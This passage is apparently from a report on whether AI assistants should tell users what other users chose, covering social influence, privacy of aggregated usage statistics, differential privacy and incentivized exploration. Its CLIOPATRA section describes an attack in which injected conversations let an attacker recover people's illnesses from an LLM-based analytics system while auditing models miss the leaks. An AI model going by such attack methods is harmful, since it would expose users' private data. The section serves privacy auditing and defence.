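Suppose 600 of 1,000 savers would choose plan A without any help, 680 after talking to an assistant, and 700 if the assistant also mentioned that most users choose plan A. Comparing the first number with the last would show 100 extra savers in plan A, but only 20 of them would be due to the statement about other users. In other cases, that statement could have a larger effect than the advice, for instance if the assistant otherwise explained both plans neutrally. If the advice already led nearly everyone to choose plan A, the statement could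 change few people's choices.

A study that separated the two would also need to look at all three kinds of likeness. The total for plan A doesn't show whether the extra 20 savers corrected a mistake or were people who could wait and would have been better off in plan B.

### What variety is worth

One argument for variety is that people learn from the results of each other's choices. If savers' final amounts vary by about £1,000 for reasons other than the plan, a true difference of £300 between the plans is easy to miss. With only 10 of 1,000 savers in plan B, the estimated difference has a standard error of £318, more than the true difference. With 100 savers in plan B it falls to £105, and with 300 to £69. So a fairly small minority is enough for later users to learn which plan pays more, and further variety adds less and less.

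If plan B turns out to be £300 worse, the 100 people who tried it in the experiment lose £30,000 between them, while later savers benefit from the result. Most users who ask for advice would not agree to be in that group. But when the evidence favours neither plan, an assistant can recommend each to half of its users at no expected cost to any of them.

Variety also makes it less likely that one bad option harms everyone. Suppose savers can choose among ten banks that look equally sound, one of which will fail. If 1,000 savers pick at random, between 81 and 119 of them will probably lose money. If they all follow the same recommendation, there is a 90% chance that nobody loses money and a 10% chance that everybody does. On average, 100 people lose money either way, but a compensation fund that could easily pay 100 people might run out if 1,000 claimed at once.

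There is still little evidence about this danger in financial markets. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) calls the possible harms of AI advice to small investors largely unexplored, while research has already documented some benefits. *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026) describes a simulation by the MIT economist Andrew Lo and colleagues of what might happen as more investors rely on generative AI. Klement says he wrote about a simulation because AI-driven investing is still too small a share of the market for anyone to observe the effect directly. Baldinger's investors may each be better off even if a market full of people with the same adviser would be more fragile.

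The case for variety as self-expression is strongest for films, books and writing, and it concerns whose choices differ as well as how much. In Matz and colleagues' second study, people with unusual tastes were no more likely than others to get unusual picks from their personalized agents, unless the agent had seen the person's own choices in the same category. An assistant could therefore give its users very varied picks overall without giving the unusual ones to the people who wanted them.

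Some differences between people are errors, and others come from the adviser. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 advised men and women to put different shares of their savings in stocks. Two-thirds of the gap arose because men and women wrote different requests, which may reflect different needs. The other third appeared when the researchers changed only the gender label on a request. Removing that third would make the advice more uniform without taking away anything savers had asked for.

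## What aggregated reports can reveal about individual users

Reports about other users can also harm the people they describe. Suppose an assistant tells users on Monday that 700 of 1,000 savers took plan A, and on Tuesday that 701 of 1,001 did. Someone who knows that a colleague was the only new saver between the two reports can compare them and work out that the colleague took plan A, even though each report covers at least 1,000 people and names nobody.

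Few people would mind a colleague learning which savings plan they chose, but the same subtraction works on a count of users who asked about bankruptcy or an HIV test. Rounding to the nearest ten only sometimes prevents this. It would turn both savings plan counts into 700, but if one more saver raised the count from 704 to 705, the rounded figure would change from 700 to 710.

### Why small groups and rare questions are dangerous

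A total for a large group hides each person's choice because working it out would require knowing what almost everyone else chose, but people in a small group often do know. Suppose an assistant reports that 7 of the 10 users at one firm chose plan A over plan B. An employee who chose plan A, and knows which six colleagues also did, learns that the other three chose plan B. If all 10 chose plan A, the report reveals everyone's choice to anyone who knows who the 10 are.

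Leaving small groups out of a report does not always hide them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a report on 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining user must have shown high frustration. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, treats such an inference as a harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

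Rare questions are risky because the question can identify the person who asked it. If an assistant reports a category for users who want to hide savings from a husband who runs the only pharmacy in a particular village, the pharmacist will know his wife asked, whatever the count. The topic matters too. Anthropic argues that narrowing a group to twenty real people is much less concerning if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship.

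Making a report more relevant to a user therefore leaves the people in it with less privacy. A saver who can leave money alone for five years learns more from the 250 savers in the same position than from all 1,000. Splitting those 250 by five age bands and ten regions would make the comparison closer but leave an average of only five people in each group.

### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

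*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without employees reading their conversations. Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, works in five steps.

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants to do. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
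2. **Clustering.** Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. **Minimum size.** The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summary.** Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

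Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be hard to give a formal privacy guarantee for such rich descriptions, so they applied several imperfect safeguards in sequence. In a test on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups, even using a broad definition that included facts about a village of 100 people or a business with 15.

Insights can also count answers to multiple-choice questions, such as which of two savings plans a user prefers. Anthropic warns that the model will pick an answer for every conversation, even when it has little evidence, unless "not applicable" is one of the options. Without that option, a provider could publish counts that include the model's guesses.

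These safeguards limit what outsiders can learn, but not what Anthropic can. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs another version of Clio that omits the minimum group size and the final audit, and can link results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see those results. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, an Anthropic help page for users, describes both versions.

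### The 2026 pilot and its privacy audit

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a pilot in which outside researchers had used Insights for their own studies. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. They received descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could object to material on grounds of user privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but not because a finding was inconvenient.

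Anthropic's staff checked every group description before passing it on. They altered or removed less than 5% of the groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around Claude's safeguards. The Stanford team found that users gave Claude consequential tasks in over half of conversations, most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

Anthropic also gave the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify a user or otherwise violate the company's threat model, which sets out the attacks the data should withstand. They identified nobody and found no other violation, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the project's wording. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number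 of users per group.

The audit is good evidence that a skilled stranger cannot easily identify users from these particular descriptions. It provides little evidence about someone who adds their own conversations before a study begins, because its threat model covers only outsiders working from published material.

### A test with a stronger attacker

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, studied an attacker who does add conversations. They built a local copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 public chatbot conversations plus one synthetic medical chat, repeating this for 100 such chats, so no real patient was at risk. The attacker wants to learn the illness of the person in the medical chat. Annamalai and colleagues assumed that the attacker

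- knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, as a friend might;
- has a list of the possible illnesses;
- knows which language models the system uses and its minimum group size;
- can create accounts and add conversations to those the system analyses;
- can read the published descriptions.

When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attacker recovered an illness from 65% of the chats and was wrong only once. With three other model families, including Claude, the attacker recovered an illness from between 17% and 20% of the chats, with no errors. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time, but an attacker would not know which of those guesses were right.

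In a further test, the attacker recovered illnesses from 163 descriptions, and the final audit flagged none of them. The auditing models often reasoned that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common information.

Larger samples gave more protection. With the Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms recovered 26% of illnesses in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues still regard 2% as a serious breach, because the attacker can be certain about the people affected.

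They reported the problem to Anthropic. They say the company commented on the attack's feasibility, acknowledged the general risk, and was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its August appendix, Anthropic says this type of attack is possible, but that its difficulty is "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and the added conversations would have to survive random sampling from a huge volume of traffic and then human review.

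Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Clio's protection would then depend mainly on how hard it is to add enough conversations, potentially millions. They cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

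Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for the pilot. If a study samples one conversation in 400, an attacker can learn nothing from it about the other 399. But an assistant that quotes statistics to its users would lose much of this protection, because it would probably count everyone instead of a sample, update its figures often and answer an attacker's questions without staff checking each reply. However, a count of users who took plan A contains no free text that could reveal someone's illness.

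Reports can also leak personal information without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted traceable text, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in synthetic conversations, then sorted 3,000 of them into groups and summarised each group. When the summaries quoted users, planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped these leaks, but reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. This was an easy test of the filter because Mehta had programmed it to recognise the planted patterns. It would have missed descriptions that identify someone without such a pattern, such as "the only pharmacist in the village".

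### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards work only if attackers know and do roughly what Anthropic expects. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever an attacker knows. It requires a published result to be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. A method M provides it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of results S,

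Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for this guarantee to fail, which is unnecessary for simple counts.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee took plan A, and already knows what the other 999 savers did. After seeing a count of plan A savers published under differential privacy with ε = 1, the employer can be at most 73% sure. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52%. Differential privacy limits only what the employer can learn from including the employee's own data. An employer who reads that 70% of savers took plan A may guess that the employee did too, but could have made the same guess if the employee had never used the assistant.

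To publish a count this way, the provider can add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. One saver can change the count by at most one, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1. The table shows the effect of this noise when everyone already knows the total number of savers.

| With ε = 1 | True count 700 of 1,000 | True count 7 of 10 |
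|---|---|---|
| Published count, 95% of the time | 697 to 703 | 4 to 10 |
| The same as a percentage | 69.7% to 70.3% | 40% to 100% |
| Chance that plan A's majority disappears | practically zero | 7% |

This noise is negligible for the larger group. If each saver has a 70% chance of taking plan A, the number who take it in a group of 1,000 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, ten times that of the noise. In a group of ten, the standard deviations from chance and from the noise are both about 1.4, so the noise further weakens a count that was already weak evidence.

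Noise also protects the colleague who joined between Monday and Tuesday. If each day's count has independent noise, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 2, so an apparent increase of one reveals very little about that colleague.

### How repeated questions use up the privacy budget

Each new answer reveals a little more. If an assistant answers the same question 100 times, adding fresh noise of this size each time, the average of its answers will almost certainly be within 0.5 of the true number of savers. Anyone who collects the answers can then round the average to get the exact number. The values of ε add up, so the 100 answers have a total ε of 100, which provides practically no privacy guarantee.

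A provider therefore sets a limit on the total, called the privacy budget. Splitting a budget of 1 equally among 100 answers leaves 0.01 for each. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 141, enough to make even a count of 700 unreliable.

An assistant can avoid most of this problem by updating its figures rarely. Once it has added noise to a count, it can repeat that figure to a million users without using more of the privacy budget. With monthly updates and a budget of 1 for the year, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 17, or 1.7 percentage points for 1,000 savers. Separate counts for non-overlapping age groups use no more of the budget than a single count, because each saver appears in only one group. Adding a breakdown by region would use more.

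Users also need some assurance that the provider keeps to its privacy budget. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which people's devices encrypt data before sending it. Protected hardware gives the decryption keys only to approved programs that add the required noise, and the system limits how many published results can use any one upload. Outsiders can inspect the programs' code.

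### What Urania's guarantee costs

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio that has a differential privacy guarantee. Urania uses a differentially private method to group conversations, adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small ones. It then samples conversations from each remaining group. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the group descriptions receives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts, so it can't reveal anything else from the conversations.

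The table shows how many of the topics found by a simplified, noise-free version of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The total ε is the sum of the amounts Urania used for grouping, group sizes, choosing the keyword list and counting keywords.

| Total ε | How many times likelier one conversation can make a result | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
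| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 150 | 8% |

When ε dropped from 17 to 5, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared, but uncommon ones are the most likely, because noise overwhelms small groups first. Language models that compared individual summaries still chose Urania's over the noise-free ones 62% to 70% of the time, but both kinds scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 when a model rated them from 1 to 5.

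Urania loses so much because it has to discover the topics as well as count them. Counting savers in two known plans is far easier, and 1,000 savers are enough for an accurate count at ε = 1.

The second column describes the worst case, and practical attacks may achieve much less. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, a privacy guarantee too weak for real use. The attacker answered correctly 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio.

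Much stronger guarantees are possible on large data sets. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. With a total ε of at most 0.04, they could still describe roughly 800 groups, on subjects such as restaurant menus and floor plans. Sampling the conversations at random from a larger set presumably helped, because an outsider cannot know whether a given conversation was included. However, the noise ruled out precise comparisons of the language people used.

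For advice about savings, a table of plans and circumstances is more useful than descriptions of topics. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sorts conversations into categories on several attributes at once, then publishes an artificial table with similar patterns. Using this table, a language model correctly answered 53% to 63% of specific questions about a public set of conversations, compared with 6% to 7% using Urania's output, though the test suited SHIP's format. A similar table could show which savings plan people chose if they could wait five years. An assistant could consult it any number of times without using more of the privacy budget.

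Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so if someone discusses savings in 20 conversations, the ε that applies to that person is up to 20 times as high. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) instead describes a method that caps each user's total contribution before adding noise. The topics are fixed in advance, as they would be for a choice between two plans. A language model then writes the report from the noisy totals alone, and a separate program rejects drafts that get a number, comparison or ranking wrong.

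### Consent to helping strangers

Users can object to such reports even if nobody can identify them from the reports. A woman who asks an assistant where to keep money while she prepares to leave her husband may not want her choice to become part of the advice strangers receive. Differential privacy limits what others can learn about her, but it does not give her a say in how the provider uses what she told the assistant.

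It also does not protect groups, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the assistant reports that most women who are preparing to leave a partner choose plan A. A suspicious husband who finds a letter about plan A then has more reason to think his wife is preparing to leave, whether or not the report counted her.

Mehta warns that users may stop asking about subjects such as mental health, domestic violence or immigration if they think their questions could appear in published statistics. Those users would then get worse advice, and the statistics would leave out some of the people with the most unusual needs. Neither Mehta nor Tamkin and colleagues measured how common this reaction is.

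In Anthropic's pilot, the METR study used only coding conversations from people who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the ordinary Claude conversations in the other two studies. Its help page tells users that it may share aggregate findings with the public. But someone who agrees to let their data be used for research or product improvement has not clearly agreed to let it be used to advise other users. Cross-user memory, which carries lessons from one user's sessions to another's, raises the same problem.

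A provider could ask each user, "May we count your choice in a total that other users see?" It could also ask which plan the user finally opened, which conversation logs rarely record. But refusals could skew the total, as the gaps in those logs do, if savers in one plan refused more often than savers in the other.

A provider that includes everyone in its reports by default can argue that each user gains from the others' experience and risks almost nothing. That argument is much stronger for choosing a savings account than for escaping a violent partner. A provider could compromise by counting ordinary choices unless users object, and sensitive ones only if users agree.

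### What data-protection law says about anonymous totals

European data-protection law covers information about identifiable people, including the conversations behind a total but not the total itself if it is truly anonymous. A provider that publishes only totals therefore still needs a legal basis for using the conversations and must tell users what it uses them for. Stricter rules apply to information about health.

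Whether a total is anonymous depends on what someone could learn from it. Anthropic judges its own releases by three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. Those criteria would rule out reports like these about the savings plans.

| Criterion | A report that would fail |
|---|---|
| No combination of details is unique to one person | The only 81-year-old saver in a named village took plan B |
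| Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere | 700 of 1,000 on Monday and 701 of 1,001 on Tuesday, if a colleague knows who joined |
| The data supports no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual | All 10 users at a named firm took plan A |

Anthropic also borrows the idea of a "motivated intruder" from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The intruder is a competent person who will use any publicly available resource to identify someone. Anthropic assumes the intruder also has the most capable AI models. Monday's and Tuesday's counts would pass almost any minimum group size, so a provider that checks only group size could publish personal data without noticing.

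## Ways of reporting that preserve independent judgement

A count that reveals nothing about individual savers can still mislead the next user if those savers copied each other or had different needs. A provider can reduce both problems by changing when the assistant asks for the user's own view, whose choices it counts, and what it reports besides the count.

### Asking before telling

When a user is choosing a savings plan, an assistant can ask which one they lean towards, and why, before it says what other users chose. The user then has to look at the plans and has their own answer to compare with the majority's. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who first wrote down their answer followed a wrong majority much less often than those who didn't. But the experimenters counted only cases in which the majority was wrong, so resisting it could only help. When the majority is right,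 committing to an answer first can keep a user from correcting a mistake.

People who form their own answer first may still use advice badly. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites research in which users relied too heavily on AI advice even when it conflicted with their own assessment. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that asking users to reflect on their own confidence did little to help them follow good suggestions and reject bad ones. A forced delay worked better in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). Users whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before making their final decision. This reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate.

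These measures take time, and a user who asked because they had no idea which plan to choose may find the first question unhelpful.

### Counting only first answers

Recording each user's leaning before showing any figure also gives the provider a better count, because earlier totals haven't influenced the answers. The savers may still have read the same websites, but their answers should amount to more independent judgements than if they had also seen the count.

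The best evidence for this comes from Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2015) tracked what users looked at before making a forecast. Users who viewed more public information gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the site's consensus forecast became less accurate because it contained less private information. The published version (2020) reports experiments confirming that independent forecasts produce a better consensus. Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts in November 2015.

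An assistant can report other users' choices and still preserve independent judgement by collecting a user's answer before showing them the first answers of others. But first answers may be careless, since some users will not have read the plans' charges yet. A provider could instead pick some users at random, explain both plans to them neutrally, and count what they finally choose without showing them any figures on what others chose.

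A large provider can measure independent choices by hiding the count from a small share of its users. If a million users ask about the plans and 1% of them never see a count, the share of that group choosing each plan is accurate to within about 1 percentage point. With only 1,000 users, hiding the count from even 5% of them would leave a margin of error of about 13 points. Users who don't see the count also lose whatever help it would have given them.

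### Showing more than the winner

When savers choose between two plans, showing the whole distribution means saying "700 and 300" instead of "most savers". Showing it matters more when people estimate a number. Suppose 600 savers think plan B would charge them about £10 for an early withdrawal, and 400 think it would charge about £110. The average is £50, which nobody believes. A user who sees both groups can tell that one of them has probably missed something, and can check the terms.

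It is unclear whether showing people more detail about others' opinions makes them more independent. In the simulations of *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds?* (2020), social influence had much stronger effects when people saw everyone's opinion than when they saw only the average. But in an experiment, *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020), estimates became more accurate in every condition. People who saw others' estimates as an unsorted list responded more readily to figures above their own than to figures below, which partly corrected a tendency to guess too low. A better reason to show the distribution is that users can notice disagreement.

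### Counting people with similar needs

Of the 1,000 savers in the earlier example, 700 took plan A, but 225 of the 250 who could leave their money alone for five years took plan B. If a user can also wait five years, the assistant should report the figure for that smaller group. Reporting it resembles using the local aggregators in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, which each learn from the people who know a particular topic.

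Reporting what similar savers chose has two drawbacks. The noise added to protect individuals' privacy distorts results most for small groups. The assistant could also cherry-pick, because if it can define "people like you" in many ways, it can find a group that supports almost any recommendation. Suppose savers are split evenly between the plans, and the assistant divides 1,000 of them into 20 groups of 50. There is a 71% chance that in one or more groups, at least 62% chose plan A. The provider should therefore define a similar saver before looking at the results.

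### Reporting outcomes and how many people replied

Outcome figures can be very persuasive even when they are weak evidence. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) mentions an Israeli court order that made the government reveal the outcomes of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The differences were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to have the operation abroad, and these transplants virtually stopped in Israel.

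An assistant should therefore say how many outcomes it has and how many are missing. Suppose 300 savers chose plan B, 40 replied to a follow-up, and 36 of those are glad they chose it. The assistant could correctly report that 90% of savers who replied are glad, but the share of all 300 could be anywhere from 12% to 99%, depending on the 260 who didn't reply. If 240 had replied and 216 were glad, the reported figure would still be 90%, but the range would be 72% to 92%, although following up that many people is expensive.

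### Giving reasons

Reporting people's reasons along with their choices lets the user check whether those reasons apply to them. If 225 savers chose plan B for the interest, a user who may lose their job next year can see that this reason doesn't account for the risk of losing their job. Reasons also reveal some of the private information that stays hidden in the cascades Bikhchandani and colleagues describe.

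In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), 5,180 people at a live event answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in small groups that tried to agree on an answer. Combining as few as four groups' answers gave a more accurate result than combining thousands of individual ones. Unlike a user reading a summary, though, group members could question each other's reasoning.

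Passing on people's reasons also gives the assistant more power, because it chooses which ones to include. *Adjust for Trust* found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when it offered supporting or opposing explanations depending on how much they trusted it. Similarly, a user about to follow the majority without much thought might benefit most from hearing why 25 savers disagreed.

### The surprisingly popular answer

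Sometimes most people are wrong and a minority knows the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to find the minority's answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose an assistant asks 100 savers whether the bank behind plan B waives its withdrawal charge for customers who lose their job. The bank does, on request, but few people know this. Sixty-five savers say no, and on average they expect 90% of people to agree. The other 35 say yes but expect 70% of people to say no, because they know the waiver is obscure.

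| | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 83% | 17% |
| Actual answers | 65% | 35% |
| Difference in percentage points | −18 | +18 |

Most people wrongly answer "no", but the correct answer, "yes", is surprisingly popular. The method works because people don't know whether there is a waiver. Nearly everyone would say "no" if there were no waiver, and somewhat fewer people would say it if there were one. People predict a share of "no" votes between these two levels, so the correct answer gets more votes than they expect.

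Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues show this with two imaginary questions. On both, two-thirds of people vote yes, yes-voters are 67% sure and no-voters are 83% sure, but the right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Only the predictions differ. People expect between 71% and 86% to vote yes on the first, and between 25% and 50% on the second.

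The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so the method had little to correct. Art professionals tended to price works too low. Given a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, while the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect accepted a high price once about 25% of the panel voted for it.

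Prelec and colleagues note that the method can't help if the available evidence is misleading, and that people could manipulate it by giving dishonest predictions. It also works only for questions with the same right answer for everybody, so an assistant could use it to work out whether a waiver exists but not which plan suits a particular user. Extending it directly to rankings would require people to predict how common each possible order is, which means 120 predictions for five plans. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore develops a version that needs only partial votes and predictions.

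The method may not suit groups of AI agents. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, in their model, the method does no better than a majority vote when the voters are language models. They argue that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, so the method has less to correct. This argument is hard to reconcile with Bang and colleagues' finding that leading models usually err in the same direction when they estimate public opinion.

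An assistant should tell the user that an unexpectedly large minority reports a waiver, and suggest asking the bank, rather than present the surprisingly popular answer as fact.

### When nobody tests the alternative

Even an honest and accurate report can stop users from learning more. If plan A looks better on the current evidence and everyone takes it, nobody finds out how plan B would have turned out. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) points out that people prefer to benefit from others' experiments without taking on the burden of experimenting themselves.

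Kremer and colleagues show how a recommender could get around this by withholding information. In their example, each option pays every user the same amount, but nobody knows how much until someone tries it. Option 1 pays between −1 and 5, and option 2 between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first user takes option 1.

If the recommender reveals the first user's result, the second user tries option 2 only if the reward from option 1 was below 0. Otherwise every later user also takes option 1. The chance that users get stuck with the worse option this way is 21%.

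Suppose the recommender instead keeps the result secret and recommends option 2 to the second user whenever option 1's reward was less than 1. The user knows this rule but not the result. If the user is told to choose option 2, option 1's reward must have been between −1 and 1. That averages 0, which is also what the user expects from option 2, so the user has no reason to refuse. The chance of getting stuck falls to 13%. Later users will accept option 2 even if option 1's reward was above 1, because the recommendation might mean that someone has already tried option 2 and found it better. Only a limited number of users have to experiment, no matter how many come after them.

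*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) studies a recommender that suggests untested products to some of its users. Suppose 40 of 100 new films are good, and people want to watch a film only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The recommender identifies 20 of the good films through its own research and recommends them to everyone. It also recommends each of the other 80 to a random half of users. Each user then gets about 60 recommendations, of which about 30 are good, just enough to make them worth following. If the recommender suggested all 100 films, only 40% would be good and users would ignore it.

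Che and Hörner call the unwarranted recommendations "spam". In their model, the best policy starts with little spam, increases it as users find it more likely that good news has arrived, and stops it when the lack of good news has made the recommender too pessimistic about the product. For products that people wouldn't try on their own, recommendations have no credibility unless the recommender has another source of information, such as its own research or fans who watch everything.

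### What this asks of honesty

Users in these models know the general rule, and following it doesn't make them worse off on average. But the rule works only because they don't know whether they are the ones testing an option. Someone who received option 2 because option 1 had yielded 0.8 would have refused it if they had known the reason. In the TSE interview *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), Hörner said that some users will get terrible recommendations so that others can benefit, and that firms should subsidise those users.

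According to Kremer and colleagues, the navigation app Waze sometimes sends a driver down a road because the app lacks information about that road. This might delay the driver by ten minutes, whereas a bad savings plan can cost a user years of interest. If an assistant says plan B suits a user when the provider mainly wants data about the plan, the assistant is also lying about why it recommends it. It could instead say that few people have tried plan B and ask whether the user would like to, with the provider covering any loss.

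Keeping earlier users' results secret may not work if users can learn about them elsewhere. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) considers users who have information that the recommender can't see. In one example, half of users privately know all earlier results. If the first option did fairly well, no recommendation that all users would accept can get the second option tested. Other kinds of message can still work in that example, but in some cases no message does. Savers can easily look up reviews, so an assistant would often face this problem.

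*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more transparent method. The provider shows users real choices and outcomes, but decides in advance which records each user will see, so it can't pick results that favour one option. It divides early users into separate groups, and each user sees only the records of their own group. By chance, the favourite option does badly in some groups, so users there try something else. Later users see everyone's results. In the simplest version, all but a small fraction of users see the full record.

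Early users still see less than the provider knows, but everything they see is true and they can take it at face value. The researchers have in mind low-stakes choices such as films and restaurants, where outcomes also arrive quickly, so their reasoning may not carry over to savings plans, where more is at stake and results take longer.

Reviewers may also distort their reviews to help later customers. In *Designing Social Learning*, Smirnov and Starkov (2024) model customers who buy for themselves but write reviews to help others. Only buyers can leave reviews, so a review that deters the next customer also stops new information from arriving. Suppose a product costs 1 and is worth 3 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and a reviewer thinks it has a 32% chance of being good. The next buyer would lose 0.04 on average, but if that purchase revealed the quality, the customer after that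 would gain 0.64 on average.

In this model, the best reviews describe very good and very bad experiences exactly, but are vague about those near the point where buying becomes worthwhile. The vague review must cover some slightly good experiences as well as slightly bad ones, or nobody would buy after reading it. If reviewers can't commit to this rule in advance, they are also vague about other experiences.

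An assistant that copied this policy would call plan B's results "mixed" when it knew that the average user lost a little. Each such statement might be defensible, but it would lead a user who asked for advice to make a worse decision. An assistant also needs vagueness less than these reviewers do, because its provider can pay for tests. Differences between users reduce that need further. If savers who can wait hear what similar savers chose, many will pick plan B for their own benefit, and their results will show how it performs.

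### Three versions of the savings answer

Suppose a user is leaning towards plan A and doesn't expect to need the money for five years. The shortest answer would be:

> Most people choose plan A.

The user can infer only that plan A got more than half of some unknown total. The answer points this user towards the wrong plan, although it is true. A better version gives the numbers and a relevant comparison:

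> Of 1,000 savers who told us which plan they opened, 700 took plan A and 300 took plan B. Among the 250 who expected to leave their money alone for five years, 225 took plan B.

Now the user can see that people in the same position mostly chose differently. They still can't tell whether those people copied each other, why they chose plan B or whether they were right to. A full report could add this, once the user has stated a view:

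> You're leaning towards plan A and don't expect to need the money for five years. Five years ago, 250 savers in your position made their choice before seeing our advice or anyone else's choice. Of these, 225 took plan B, mostly for the interest, and 25 took plan A, mostly in case they needed the money in an emergency. We have since heard from 180 of those who took plan B. Of these, 160 left their money alone and ended up £300 better off than they would have been in plan A. The other 20 withdrew early and ended up £600 worse off. Neither plan's terms have changed.

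From this the user can work out that 11% of the savers who replied needed their money early despite expecting not to, and that plan B left those who replied £200 better off on average. Even if all 45 who didn't reply had withdrawn early, the average gain would still be £40. The user can also see from the reasons that they should consider how likely an emergency is.

The full report takes much longer to read, so an assistant might give the comparison with similar savers first and offer the rest. The full report also needs five years of records, which a new plan won't have. The user still has to decide. Someone who thinks their chance of needing the money early is more than one in three should choose plan A, whatever the other 225 did.

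## Arguments and rules on whether assistants should volunteer popularity information

A saver who asks only "which plan should I take?" has not asked what other savers chose, so the provider must decide whether the assistant should mention it. Few people have argued about this question for AI assistants. The main positions come from older debates about opinion polls, testimony and selling, and three cases show where they differ.

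- A user asks whether to let a program install updates automatically. Of 1,000 other users, 920 have automatic updates on, which is the factory setting.
- A man with low-risk prostate cancer asks whether to have surgery or have doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it grows.
- A voter asks whether to support a new tram line in a city referendum.

The table shows what an assistant might add to its answer under four different policies.

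| Policy | Automatic updates | Prostate cancer | Referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer popularity information | 92% of users have them on | Share of similar men who choose monitoring | Latest polls |
| Give it only on request | How updates work | What each option involves | Arguments on each side |
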